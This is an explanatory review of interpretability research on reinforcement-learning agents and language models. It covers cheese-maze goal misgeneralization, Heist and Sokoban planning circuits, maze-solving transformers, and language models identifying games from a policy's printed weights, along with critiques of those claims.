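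*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a follow-up from July 2023, looked near the end of the same network for the agent's choice of where to go. In the last convolutional layer, channel 121 is very active when the agent should go up to reach the cheese. In large mazes with the cheese in its training region, the way to the cheese was almost always up when the channel was strongly active. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent still went up in 95% of the mazes with strong activity, but that usually wasn't the way to the cheese. Across 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, changing this channel's activity raised the share in which the agent found the cheese from 40% to 52%.

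Channel 121 therefore looks more like a signal to move up than a representation of a location or a goal. Both the cheese and the corner can activate it. The network must convert the cheese's location into that signal somewhere between the two layers, and the weights alone may do this, without any activation that represents the goal of reaching the cheese.

Another reader proposed looking for this step by subtracting the cheese vector at each layer in turn. Subtracting it from the input image just erases the cheese, so the layer where the method stops working should be roughly where the agent starts planning its moves. Turner had tried the subtraction at all the available layers and picked the one with interesting results, so a systematic test would take little extra work. It would show how far into the network the cheese's location stays separate from the choice of move, but not whether the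 network represents a desire.

Telling a signal for an object's location apart from a signal for the agent's target requires varying the object's position and value independently. One could train an agent in mazes that contain both cheese and a gem, each placed at random, with the wall color showing which one gives the reward in that episode. After finding the channels that follow the cheese, the researcher would change only the wall color. A signal for the cheese's location would stay where it is, while a signal for the agent's current target would move to the gem. Next, the researcher would resample those channels from the same maze with the other wall color. If the agent switched targets, the channels would carry information about what it is pursuing. In the original network's mazes, cheese is the only object and its value never changes, so both interpretations predict the same results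 for most edits.

A partial test doesn't require training a new agent. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) decodes a language model's map of a grid world from its activations, then checks whether the model's moves would be optimal if that map were correct. A researcher could similarly fit a probe for the cheese's position in the maze agent and apply it in mazes where the agent passes the cheese by. If the probe still located the cheese, failure to detect it would be an unlikely explanation for the agent's behavior.

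### What the researchers knew, and what a blind analyst could have done

The researchers knew from the start that cheese gave the reward, and they chose its position as the variable to look for. They got the cheese vector by deleting the cheese, which led them to channel 55, and they found the rest of the 11 channels by moving the cheese in the editor.

An analyst who had the network and saved pictures from the game, but no description of the game, would have to discover that the yellow object matters. One way is to list the channels with a single small peak that moves from maze to maze. The list would probably include channel 55, along with channels that follow the mouse. Because convolutional layers roughly preserve position, the analyst could check what the picture shows at each peak and, for channel 55, find a yellow patch.

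An analyst can also start from the pictures. Trim and Grayston point out that although each pixel consists of three numbers, the pixels fall into only four groups: dark brown, light brown, yellow and gray. The analyst can find such groups without knowing what they represent, then test how the network responds to each.

Newer tools can also propose candidates without labels. One is the sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to describe activations as combinations of a few features from a large collection. *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026) trains one on a robot policy's activations, but then uses probes for particular behaviors to select the features to edit. Researchers have to choose which behaviors to probe for, so the selection still depends on their knowledge.

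Moving the cheese required a maze generator that could redraw the maze with the cheese in a different place. A blind analyst could imitate this by cutting the yellow patch out of a saved picture, filling the gap with the surrounding color, and pasting the patch elsewhere. Some of the edited pictures would show impossible mazes, with cheese inside a wall, but the network would still produce activations for them.

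Subtracting the average activations of recorded episodes that ended at the corner from those of episodes that ended at the cheese seems easier but can fail. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) show why in *Policy Gradient Steering*. They trained memoryless agents in a small grid world where two routes lead to the same goal, then tried to make them prefer the upper route. At the fork, the agent sees the same picture whichever way it is about to go, so its activations are identical and their difference is zero. Any difference between the episode averages comes from later squares and reflects the consequences of the choice.

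The agents took the upper route with a probability of 0.43 before steering and 0.41 when steered with this kind of contrast. Poupart and colleagues raised the probability to 0.82 by calculating how each activation would have to change to make the actions leading to the upper route more likely, but this method requires the analyst to say which behavior to encourage. The cheese vector avoided the problem at the fork because someone who knew about the cheese had chosen two pictures that differed in the cheese itself.

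An analyst could also use retargeting as a blind search, raising each of the 32,768 activations in turn for one saved picture and recording how the action probabilities change. Edits in channel 55 should tend to send the agent toward the edited place, while in most channels the changes would probably have little to do with where the edit was. The analyst would have to try several strengths, since +5.5 was the result of tuning, and work out what each output does. Comparing each action with the next picture would show that the network's 15 outputs produce only five distinct actions and that seven of the outputs do nothing. The whole search takes little compute because the network is small.

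The researchers called the corner the historical goal location because they knew where the cheese had been in training. But a blind analyst could discover the agent's tendency to head there by deleting the yellow patch and seeing where the agent goes. When Trim and Grayston removed the cheese from one maze, the agent moved up with a probability of over 80%. In another maze, where the path to the corner began with a step left, it went left with a probability of 96%, so it wasn't simply preferring to go up.

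Someone who found both tendencies still couldn't tell which one had been rewarded. The experimenter might have rewarded reaching the corner, and the agent never learned to ignore the cheese, or might have rewarded reaching the cheese and usually put it near the corner. Pictures saved during training would largely settle this by showing that the cheese was always in the top right and that episodes ended when the mouse reached it, but that evidence comes from the environment rather than the network.

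The saved network also contains a critic, which the analyst could test by pasting the yellow patch close to the mouse and then far away. If the critic predicts more reward when the patch is close, that would suggest that the cheese gives reward. But this result could be misleading, because the CoinRun critic's predictions rose at the end of the level whether or not a coin was there.

An analyst with only the weights has no pictures to edit. They could search for inputs that strongly activate each channel, and for channel 55 they might get a yellow spot, but they wouldn't know that the spot is an object or that the network's inputs show mazes. With saved pictures, a careful blind analyst might report that the agent goes to yellow patches, especially near the top right, and otherwise heads for the top-right corner. That report would describe this agent better than "the cheese", which is the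 experimenter's answer.

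## Choosing among targets, planning and learned movement rules, 2024 to 2026

Researchers can use the Procgen game Heist to study how a network chooses among several objects, which they can't do with a maze that has one piece of cheese. Heist levels contain up to three keys and a gem, and the locks force the agent to collect the blue key first, then the green, then the red, and finally the gem. Because this order is fixed, the network could store it in its weights and use its activations to represent the next target, which changes as the agent collects each key.

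### Keys before the gem

The Heist study extended the maze work to this game. Its network had five convolutional layers, a third as many as the maze network, and trained for about 800 million steps on an unlimited supply of levels. The study then placed the agent in a cross-shaped maze without locks, with one of the four objects at the end of each arm. The agent could have walked straight to the gem, but 93% of the time it went to the blue key first. It had apparently learned the order as a habit that no longer depended on the locks.

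To see how the network distinguishes the targets, the researchers ran the agent through a T-shaped maze. At every step they made four versions of the picture, each with a different object in the same place, and recorded the average activation of each channel. The same channels responded to all four objects at different strengths, and their averages rose and fell together along the route (correlations averaged 0.96 in one layer and 0.93 in another). The researchers found no equivalent of the maze network's cheese channels.

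This suggested a crude way to change the target by adding the same number to every activation in a layer. In a late convolutional layer, adding 4.8 sent the agent to the green key 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key 52% of the time. The gem was harder to select, and the best result, 50%, came from edits to the first layer. The researchers couldn't predict which number would produce which target, and they are unsure why subtraction favors the red key.

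Maps of single channels gave a partial explanation. Strongly negative activations covered the parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit, and they faded as it collected each object. One channel's average activation rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over an episode. When the researchers set the activations in three arms of the cross to zero, the agent always went to the fourth, even after they shuffled the objects among the arms. Zeroing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to produce this effect.

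The study describes the negative values both as suppressing targets that have to wait and as marking places worth visiting. The zeroing test supports the second description, because if the values suppressed targets, zeroing them should have attracted the agent. Instead, the agent avoided a zeroed arm whatever it contained, so the signal looks more like a map of unfinished areas than a representation of "the blue key".

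Steering with difference vectors, the method that had produced the cheese vector, worked much less well than adding a constant. The researchers also trained sparse autoencoders, expecting them to find a separate feature for each object, but the features had the same mixed responses as the original channels. Edits at a single location could redirect the agent, though most required values beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activity.

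Linear probes identified the current target with up to 99% accuracy. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the four objects are targeted in a fixed order. The current target is always the first one still on the board, so a probe could identify it from the picture alone.

A blind analyst with the simulator could have tried adding constants without knowing anything about keys. But they would have had to watch where the agent went, and watching alone shows that it prefers the blue key.

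### Sokoban and an agent that paces

In Heist, the researchers looked for a target. Researchers working on the puzzle game Sokoban looked for the route to a target and also found some of the game's rules.

In Sokoban, the player has to push boxes onto marked squares, called targets. Moving into a box pushes it one square in the same direction if the square beyond is free. The player can't pull boxes or push two at once, so a box in a corner is stuck for good and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In these studies, a program generates levels with four boxes and four targets in an area of eight by eight squares. The agent gets a reward of +1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking one off, +10 for finishing the level and −0.1 for every step.

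The studies used the deep repeating ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent network that Arthur Guez and co-authors introduced in 2019. Its memory has three layers of 32 channels, and each channel is a grid that lines up with the board. The network runs through all three layers three times per move, and each run is called a tick. It has no built-in simulator of the game, so any ability to look ahead has to come from training.

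In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) showed the network the opening position several times before letting it move. Six of these "thinking steps" raised its success rate by 4.7%, with larger gains on harder levels. On the levels it solved only with the extra time, the agent had put its first box on a target about four steps too early when it played without the pause.

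The agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, seemingly to gain thinking time, although every step reduced its reward by 0.1. On medium-difficulty levels, the researchers counted 13,702 such cycles, most of which began in the first five steps. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start eliminated about three quarters of the early cycles. When the researchers replaced each cycle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent then made the same moves as it had after the cycle for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

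New agents were also trained with the option to stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller that penalty was, the more often the agents stood still, while the total number of steps spent in cycles or standing still hardly changed. This makes it unlikely that most cycles are accidents. But a network that only needs a few ticks for its activations to settle might also benefit from a delay, so behavior alone doesn't show that the agent uses the time to plan.

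### Decoding a plan and changing it

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plan in a DRC agent's memory. They chose two quantities in advance for every square of the board: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either could be "never", and an observer can fill them in only after the episode is over.

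Their linear probes received only the 32 activations that one layer stored for the square in question, so each probe had 160 weights. They trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. Probes that read the memory did far better than probes that read the picture of the board, so information about future moves was easier to extract from the memory.

The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from both ends, and some changed after running into an obstacle. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five steps, the decoded routes became more accurate over the 15 extra ticks.

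To test whether the agent follows these routes, they built levels with a short path and a long one, then tried to make it take the long one. A probe has one list of weights, $w_k$, for each answer $k$. Adding this list to the memory $g$ at a square,

$$g' = g + w_k,$$

makes the memory look more like that answer to the probe. The researchers added "never" along the short path and the appropriate direction at the start of the long path. They designed 25 levels in which the agent itself had two paths and 25 in which a box did, and made eight versions of each by rotation and reflection. The table gives the share of levels that the agent solved by the long path.

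| Layer edited | Agent's path | Box's path | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's path, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 56.2% | 33.7% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 72.7% | 29.8% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 80.6% | 27.8% | 4.1% |

Most of the results for random vectors varied widely between sets, but the trained vectors clearly did better. Bush and colleagues also examined versions of the agent saved during training. Versions with better-formed plans in memory tended to solve more levels when given extra time.

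In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues used the standard hard levels, which are a harder test than handmade levels with two obvious paths, and edited only the square where the box or agent currently stood. Edits to the box's direction changed the next move as intended in 49% of cases. This rose to 82.5% when they counted a case as a success if any alternative direction worked, excluding pushes that would obviously get the box stuck. Edits to the agent's own direction succeeded in only 7% of cases, or 21% by the looser count, although the probe predicted that direction fairly well. When the researchers stopped forcing a bad plan on the agent, it usually formed a better one.

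The decoded plans also help explain the pacing. The F1 score measures how well a probe finds the true cases without false alarms, and 100% is perfect. At the start of a cycle, the plan's F1 score was 51%, compared with 68% at matching times outside cycles. The score then rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles and by 0.60 points per step outside them.

### Channels that store paths

A probe can mix information from many channels. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected each of the 96 memory channels of the network from the 2024 study and found that many could be read directly.

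| Group | Channels | Active on a square when |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | the agent will push a box from there in the channel's direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | the agent will leave it in the channel's direction |
| Combined paths | 29 | a path crosses it in one of several directions |
| Next action | 8 | the agent is about to move in the channel's direction |
| Objects | 8 | it holds a target or, in some channels, a box or the agent |
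| No label | 21 | the researchers found no clear pattern |

The first three groups are the "path channels". A box that has to go down twice and then right twice produces two active squares in a "down" channel and two in a "right" channel. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves, while others cover later moves. This lets the network store two plans for the same square, such as pushing one box right across it now and another down across it later.

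The researchers erased what a group of channels had carried over from the previous move and let the network recompute those channels from the current picture. Doing this to the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels and 41.3% for 37 randomly chosen path channels.

Editing channels also controlled the agent better than editing along a probe's direction had. Across 10,000 moves, edits to the box-movement channels made the agent take a chosen alternative move 86.3% of the time, and edits to the agent-movement channels did so 53.2% of the time. The rate for agent-movement channels is lower because they affect the next move only when the agent isn't pushing a box. Taufeeque and colleagues think the earlier probes did worse because they also gave weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan.

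### A movement rule in the weights

To find out how the paths grow, Taufeeque and colleagues looked at the kernels that connect the path channels. A kernel is the small grid of weights that a convolutional layer applies at every position. The kernels that update this network's memory are three by three.

Here is a simplified example. A corridor has five squares, numbered from left to right, with a box on square 2 and a wall on square 5. Let $p(s)$ be the activation at square $s$ in a channel for pushing boxes right, and let $w(s)$ be 1 for a wall and 0 otherwise. One pass through the layer computes

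$$p_{\text{new}}(s) = \mathrm{clip}\big(p(s) + p(s-1) - 2\,w(s+1),\ 0,\ 1\big)$$

where "clip" turns anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 1 into 1. The first two terms come from a kernel with a weight of 1 in the center and a weight of 1 just to the left. The third comes from a kernel that reads the map of walls and has a weight of −2 just to the right.

| | Square 1 | Square 2 (box) | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 (wall) |
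|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After one pass | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After two passes | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the first pass, square 3 receives the 1 from square 2. A box pushed right from square 2 lands on square 3, so the next push starts there. In the second pass, square 4 receives a 1 from square 3, but the wall beside square 4 contributes −2, and the total of −1 becomes 0. The stored path therefore has two pushes, which leave the box on square 4 against the wall.

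The weight on the left encodes the rule that pushing a box right moves it one square to the right. The weight of −2 encodes the rule that boxes can't enter walls. These rules are in the weights, unlike the physics estimates, which are in the robot hand's memory.

The real network spreads this work over several kernels, but averaging them shows the same pattern for all four directions. One set of kernels extends paths forward from boxes, and a reversed set extends them backward from targets. Other kernels add turns, but their weights are smaller, so a path tends to continue straight until something blocks it. The channel for the agent moving down copies a channel for boxes moving down, but one square higher, because the player has to stand behind a box to push it.

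The network's path channels can also take negative values, which it uses to abandon dead ends. When a path reaches a wall, a negative value there spreads back along the path and weakens it, so an alternative can grow. In one 20-by-20 level, the researchers made the negative values positive, and the network planned a route straight through the wall. They repeated this edit across 512 levels wherever a path next to a negative value was fading. The edit stopped the fading in 85% of cases for the channels that hold distant moves and in 49% for those that hold imminent ones.

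The kernels also explained why the network failed on larger boards. It had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. With replacement final layers that could handle other sizes, it solved simple zigzag levels up to 15 by 15 but no larger, because the path's activations faded with distance. Multiplying the memory kernels by 1.2 let it solve these levels up to 25 by 25, which is good evidence that the extension kernels do what the researchers think.

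The network's design limits the size of the step, because a three-by-three kernel can't move anything more than one square per pass. The network had to learn the directions, the effect of walls and the agent's position behind the box during training. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed similar extension kernels. But all five had learned ordinary Sokoban, so the comparison doesn't show how the kernels would differ under another rule.

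### Something like a value function

When there are two possible paths for the same box, the kernels that connect different directions make the stronger path suppress the weaker one. In a level with two equally good paths, removing the kernels between "down" and "right" left both active. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the path activations to a value function, which scores how good an action is in a given state. Targets add positive activation and obstacles add negative activation, and both spread along the path. The network then keeps the path with the strongest activation.

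The comparison to a value function is loose, and the researchers call it "sort of a value function" in their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*. The reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, so a value function should score a longer path lower, but the path channels contain no such penalty. The agent usually takes the shorter path because that path connects the box to the target first.

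The researchers wrote two unfinished paths into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. The network chose the longer path when both were two squares short of the target, but chose the shorter path when it had two squares to go and the longer one had three. An analyst who looked for the step penalty in these channels would not find it, even though it was part of the reward throughout training.

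The researchers present the agent as an example of a mesa-optimizer, a trained network that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. In their 2024 study, they found no probe that could read the value of each plan, and concluded with low confidence that the network didn't generate several plans and pick the best. In the later work they did find paths competing, so the disagreement is now mostly about whether this competition counts as evaluating plans. The network favors whichever path connects first, even if it is longer, which is some reason to say that the competition doesn't count.

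### How much knowledge of Sokoban went into the labels

Bush and colleagues chose their two quantities because they knew what a Sokoban player would need to plan. Their method would have missed a plan stored in some other form. The later inspection of channels was more open-ended, since the researchers looked at every channel and left 21 unlabeled. They still assigned the label "box down" by comparing channel activity with how boxes moved afterward.

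They also needed such comparisons to align the channels with the board, because many are displaced by a square or two. For each channel, they tried different displacements and kept the one at which 17 known features best predicted its activity. Five described the current picture, such as empty targets, and the other 12 described future moves. The predictions had a correlation of 0.66 with the activity of the box-movement channels and 0.48 with that of the combined path channels, not much above the 0.40 for unlabeled channels. The researchers regard these as lower bounds because a linear fit misses much of what the channels do.

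For the four additional networks, a program labeled the channels by testing how well each one predicted future moves and keeping the very accurate ones. On the original network, its box and agent labels had an F1 score of 74% compared with the manual labels. This saves labor, but people had already programmed it to look for boxes, agents and directions.

The averaged kernels depend on this work, because the researchers had to know which channels represented "right" before they could average the kernels between them. An analyst with only the weights would see many kernels that shift activity, some by different amounts, and couldn't easily tell whether a shift came from a displaced channel or a movement rule. Kernels that connect a channel to itself avoid this problem, since both ends have the same displacement. An analyst who started with these kernels could probably find four groups that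 spread activity in four directions.

The analyst might also work backward from the outputs. The final layers take input from a few channels that each represent one action, and these connect to the path channels. The analyst could then use the weights that process the picture to work out which colors start a path and which stop it. The resulting description might be that something spreads from brown and red squares, one square at a time, and stops at black ones. The analyst would need pictures from the game, or would have to recognize Sokoban, to add that the brown squares are boxes that a player pushes.

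### Transformers and language models in grid worlds

Other studies have looked for maps and goals in transformers, the type of network behind language models. These networks receive a maze as text that usually includes the goal's location. Interventions are especially important here because a probe may only recover information from the input.

In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on correct routes through mazes, without rewards. The input listed every open connection between neighboring squares, followed by the start and the target. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the transformers' activations, then used the known mazes to match features with connections. In one model, each connection had its own feature.

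Switching on the feature for a missing connection could make the model route its path through a wall. Adding connections generally worked better than removing them. In a second model, adding one worked in 35% of cases and removing one never did, but this model already failed on the longer inputs the removal test required. The autoencoders themselves needed no labels. A blind analyst could have named many of the features from the text that activated them, because that text contains the two squares' coordinates.

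Language models are harder to steer this way. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports that probes on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, could approximately locate the agent and the goal. On average, 58% of the model's suboptimal moves would have been optimal on the map the probes decoded, which suggests that many of its mistakes came from an imprecise internal map.

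The researchers then copied activations into the first prompt from a second one, in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Copying a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts, while copying all layers at once always did. Replacing all layers at the grid's position in the text in effect gives the model the other grid, so the all-layer result provides little evidence about where the goal is represented.

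The same study removed the door from a grid but left its key, which was then useless. The language model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went toward the key. The researchers suspect that this attraction came from a general association between keys and progress in games, whereas the Heist agent's preference for the blue key came from its training on Heist.

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) continued this work in a nine-by-nine grid with a key and a locked door. Before the model began its written reasoning, probes identified with 100% accuracy whether it had the key and whether the door was open. After the reasoning, accuracy was about 89% for both. The model didn't always act on such information. In three examples, it chose a direction that it correctly reported was blocked by a wall.

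Okcu and colleagues then copied part of the written reasoning from one decision into another, and the model's choice followed the copied text. The edits they tried on activations during the reasoning gave only limited control. The model's preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through its reasoning. For an agent like this, editing the text it writes may work better than editing the activations where a probe finds the map.

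This isn't true of every language model. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) tested a model on programming tasks. They copied the outputs of 122 attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) from one program to a second program in another programming language. The model then carried out the original program's next step in the second program in up to 96% of cases.

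## Language models name the game from a policy's weights, November 2026

In the studies of mazes and Sokoban, people ran a network, recorded its activations and compared them with events in a game they knew. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave a language model much less information. They pasted the weights of a small policy network into a prompt as text and asked GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September, what game the network played. Astra had no tools, so it could not run the network or do arithmetic in code. It correctly named the game for all four networks, which played Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway.

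### What Astra knew

The researchers had trained the networks on simplified versions of the games, played on 10-by-10 grids. In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom to bounce a ball into bricks. In Freeway, an Atari game from 1981, the player crosses lanes of traffic.

Each cell feeds the network five inputs, one per channel, and the prompt explained what each channel stood for. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) lists the labels as agent, moving objects, reward targets, obstacles and previous frame. The previous frame lets a network without memory detect which way things are moving.

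That makes 500 inputs. The network has 17,253 weights, which matches two layers of 32 units followed by five outputs, one per action:

| Part of the network | Multipliers | Offsets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 inputs to 32 units | 16,000 | 32 | 16,032 |
| 32 units to 32 units | 1,024 | 32 | 1,056 |
| 32 units to 5 outputs | 160 | 5 | 165 |
| Whole network | | | 17,253 |

The first layer holds 93% of the weights. A critic would have added at least 33 more, so Astra saw only the policy.

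Astra knew from the prompt that the network had learned to play a game on this grid by reinforcement learning. The prompt did not include the game's name or rules, a list of candidate games, the reward function, or any pictures or records of play. But Astra could tell from the label "reward targets" which objects were tied to reward, which is a large part of the goal.

Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, compared the four prompts and found that only the weights differed. A model that always answered "Breakout" would have been right once. Even a guesser who knew the four games and picked one at random each time would have had only a 1 in 256 chance of getting all four right, so Astra's answers must have depended on the weights.

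### The first layer as a picture

The inputs cover the grid row by row, with five for each cell. If we count from zero, input 435 belongs to cell 87 (435 divided by 5), at row 8, column 7. The division leaves no remainder, so the input is the cell's first channel, which marks the agent. Row 8 is the lowest row the agent can reach, because walls fill the outer edge of the grid.

Each unit in the first layer adds up its inputs:

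$$z_j = b_j + \sum_i W_{ij}\,x_i$$

Suppose $x_i$ is 1 when the object is in that cell and 0 otherwise. For each recorded step, training calculates how to change the weight $W_{ij}$ by multiplying $x_i$ by $\delta_j$, which measures how much a small change in $z_j$ would change the training objective. If the agent never enters a cell, $x_i$ is always 0, so the weights for "agent in this cell" stay at their small random starting values. If the agent often enters the cell and its presence there matters for the next move, those weights usually grow.

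To see which inputs matter, an analyst can combine the 32 weights that leave each input into a single size:

$$s_i = \sqrt{W_{i1}^2 + W_{i2}^2 + \cdots + W_{i32}^2}$$

In a smaller invented example, the board is four by four and the layer has only two units. For the bottom-left cell, the agent's weights are 0.6 and −0.8, so their size is $\sqrt{0.36 + 0.64} = 1$. For the top-left cell they are 0.03 and 0.04, which gives 0.05. The sizes for the whole agent channel might look like this:

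| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Row 2 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Row 3 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Row 4 | 1.00 | 1.31 | 1.24 | 0.92 |

The agent apparently spent all of its training on the bottom row, and something that only moves from side to side along the bottom of a game is probably a paddle. According to Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi and colleagues explain the Breakout answer the same way, reasoning that the agent's weights lie along the bottom row, so it is a paddle and the game is Breakout. Astra reported 99% confidence in that answer.

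The last step needs more than the agent channel, because the cannon in Space Invaders also moves along the bottom. In the other channels, bricks would show up as reward targets in the top rows, and a ball would leave large weights for moving objects across the middle.

A maze leaves two kinds of traces in a policy's weights. The agent never enters a wall, so the weights for its position there stay small. A fixed wall also has an input of 1 at every step, so training changes its weights by exactly the same amounts as those of every other fixed wall. Eam and Skye (2026) note in *What Did Astra See?* that Astra drew a diagram of the Pac-Man maze from the weights.

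Eam and Skye also tested informally whether Astra could recognize an ordinary picture from raw numbers, which is harder than arranging 500 inputs into a labeled grid. They gave it the color values of a playing card as a long line of text, without the picture's width or any hint that it was a card. Astra's best guess, the jack of spades, was correct, and it gave the same answer after they squeezed the picture from 100 pixels wide to 94.

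### What the picture leaves out

Suppose a Breakout network always moves its paddle toward the ball. Swapping the final layer's weights and offsets for "left" and "right" would make the paddle move away from the ball instead, but would leave the first layer, and any picture of it, unchanged. An analyst who looked only at the first layer would answer "Breakout" for both networks, although one plays well and the other loses at once.

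To tell whether an agent chases or avoids the ball, a reader has to follow positive and negative weights through both later layers and know which output moves the paddle left. If the reader doesn't know which output that is, an agent that avoids the ball looks the same as one that chases it with reversed controls, as in the corridor.

The picture therefore mostly shows where things were during training. For a famous game such as Breakout, this is enough to identify the rules and the goal, because anyone who recognizes the game already knows them.

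Working out exactly what a network computes seems to be harder for Astra than recognizing a layout. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites a finding by Liu and Yang that Astra, without tools, read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse on networks of 3,457. The game networks are five times larger than the larger of these, but a few groups of large weights can be enough to identify a game.

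### The criticisms

Takehi and colleagues wrote that language models read and write weights "well past what we'd expect from humans or conventional algorithms". Takehi suggested in a post on X that models may come to treat raw weights as "readable, editable code" (quoted in Franzen, 2026, *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*). Objections appeared the next day.

Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, made the heatmaps for all four games with three lines of Python. The lines load the saved network, take the first layer's weights, then arrange them by row, column and channel and compute the size for each input. Goedecke argued that a good human researcher could do everything in the post, and that anyone shown the heatmaps without the games' names could probably identify at least three of the four.

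A commenter disagreed that the heatmaps were so obvious. Goedecke attributed this to unfamiliarity with the small games researchers use, but didn't report showing the maps to people who hadn't seen the answers. This matters because someone who already knows a map comes from Breakout will easily see a paddle in it.

Computing all the sizes takes 16,000 squarings, and Goedecke accepts that doing this without a calculator is superhuman. Astra may have needed much less arithmetic, since a reader can find the large rows by looking for large numbers. Whether Astra beats a human matters little for blind reading, because if three lines of code are enough, an analyst can recover the layout of a small grid world without a frontier model, as long as they know the order of the inputs and the meaning of the channels.

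Maier's objection concerns that information. The researchers designed the games themselves and labeled the channels by role, and the explanation of the Breakout answer shows how much the labels reveal. Without them, an analyst would have five unnamed maps, one of them bright along the bottom row. The bright row could be the agent or objects that the agent has to reach.

Maier also thinks four correct answers are few. They are enough to rule out luck, since the prompts were otherwise identical, but they can't show how Astra would do on a game it had never read about, because all four games are well known. Maier does credit the researchers with releasing every prompt, reply and network, and reports that an audit of all 1,125 model turns confirmed that Astra had only the tools each experiment allowed.

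Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, accused the researchers of presenting two different techniques as one. In three of the experiments, including the one on naming games, Astra worked directly from weights printed as text. In the others that involved existing networks, it wrote Python programs to analyze them, as a human engineer would. The best-known result used the second technique. After running code and testing the model on practice problems, Astra edited 0.016% of a small language model's weights, which raised the model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%, mainly by stopping it from repeating itself.

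This criticism is fair to the post as a whole, but it doesn't weaken the result on naming games or a second experiment that is harder to explain by a picture of the first layer. In that experiment, a policy with 172,000 weights had to back a car up before jumping a ramp, and it failed in all 256 episodes. Astra received the weights and a recording of one failure. Without tools, it changed 3.5% of the weights, and the policy then succeeded in all 1,024 episodes. Astra must have worked out something about how the weights affect the car's actions. But it was an informed analyst, because it knew what was going wrong, and this was one edit to one policy.

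### On a laptop, and with other models

Willison gave the same prompts to Qwen 3.8 27B, a model small enough to run on a laptop. Three of the four runs had finished at the time of writing:

| Network | Qwen's answer | Stated confidence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | A simplified Pac-Man | 72% | 46 minutes |
| Pong | Pong | 75% | 65 minutes |
| Breakout | Breakout or a similar game | 88% | 52 minutes |

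Qwen described the layouts in some detail, including Pong's paddle on the right and wall blocks in the center and corners of the Pac-Man maze. It also wrote that missing the ball in Breakout "ends the episode or gives penalty". The policy's weights contain no record of either outcome, so this probably came from Qwen's prior knowledge of Breakout.

A larger test suggests that Willison's three correct answers were lucky. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute ran Qwen 33 times on each of four networks. It correctly named Breakout 15 times, Pac-Man 14 times, Freeway 12 times and Pong 9 times, or 50 out of 132 (38%). At those rates, single attempts at Breakout, Pac-Man and Pong would all be correct about 5% of the time.

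The researchers also shuffled the numbers within each layer, which destroys the picture but keeps the same values. Qwen then named the original game in only 15% of runs, so it was getting some information from the unshuffled weights. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 named the right game in all 12 of their runs and fell to chance on shuffled weights.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that had also named Breakout for Willison, was right in 11 of 12 runs. In the other run it called Pac-Man Sokoban, a reasonable error if it had found a maze and was looking for a game to match.

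Weaker models answered from their priors rather than from the weights. Claude Opus 4.5 answered "Freeway" for 19 of 20 game networks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered "Pac-Man" for seven of eight shuffled networks, with a median confidence of 80%, higher than Qwen's confidence in two of its correct answers to Willison. A model's stated confidence is therefore poor evidence that it has read the game from the weights.

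### Games without a famous name

The Turing Institute researchers then designed three new games and trained networks on them. Astra recovered where things were on the board, but mostly missed how the games worked, including which action did what. It often named a familiar game even when the mechanics didn't fit. These results are consistent with Astra reading the layout from the first layer and filling in the rest from memory.

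Ahmed found a similar split in networks that classify images. Claude Opus 5.5 received about 125,000 weights as text, with no labels except the colors of the input channels. It correctly recognized networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures of vehicles and animals, but gave the same answer for all three networks trained on pictures of fast food. Ahmed then moved the vehicle classes to different outputs. Claude still used the weights to group these outputs together, but it named them by recalling the collection's usual order, so it mistook the airplane output for the bird output.

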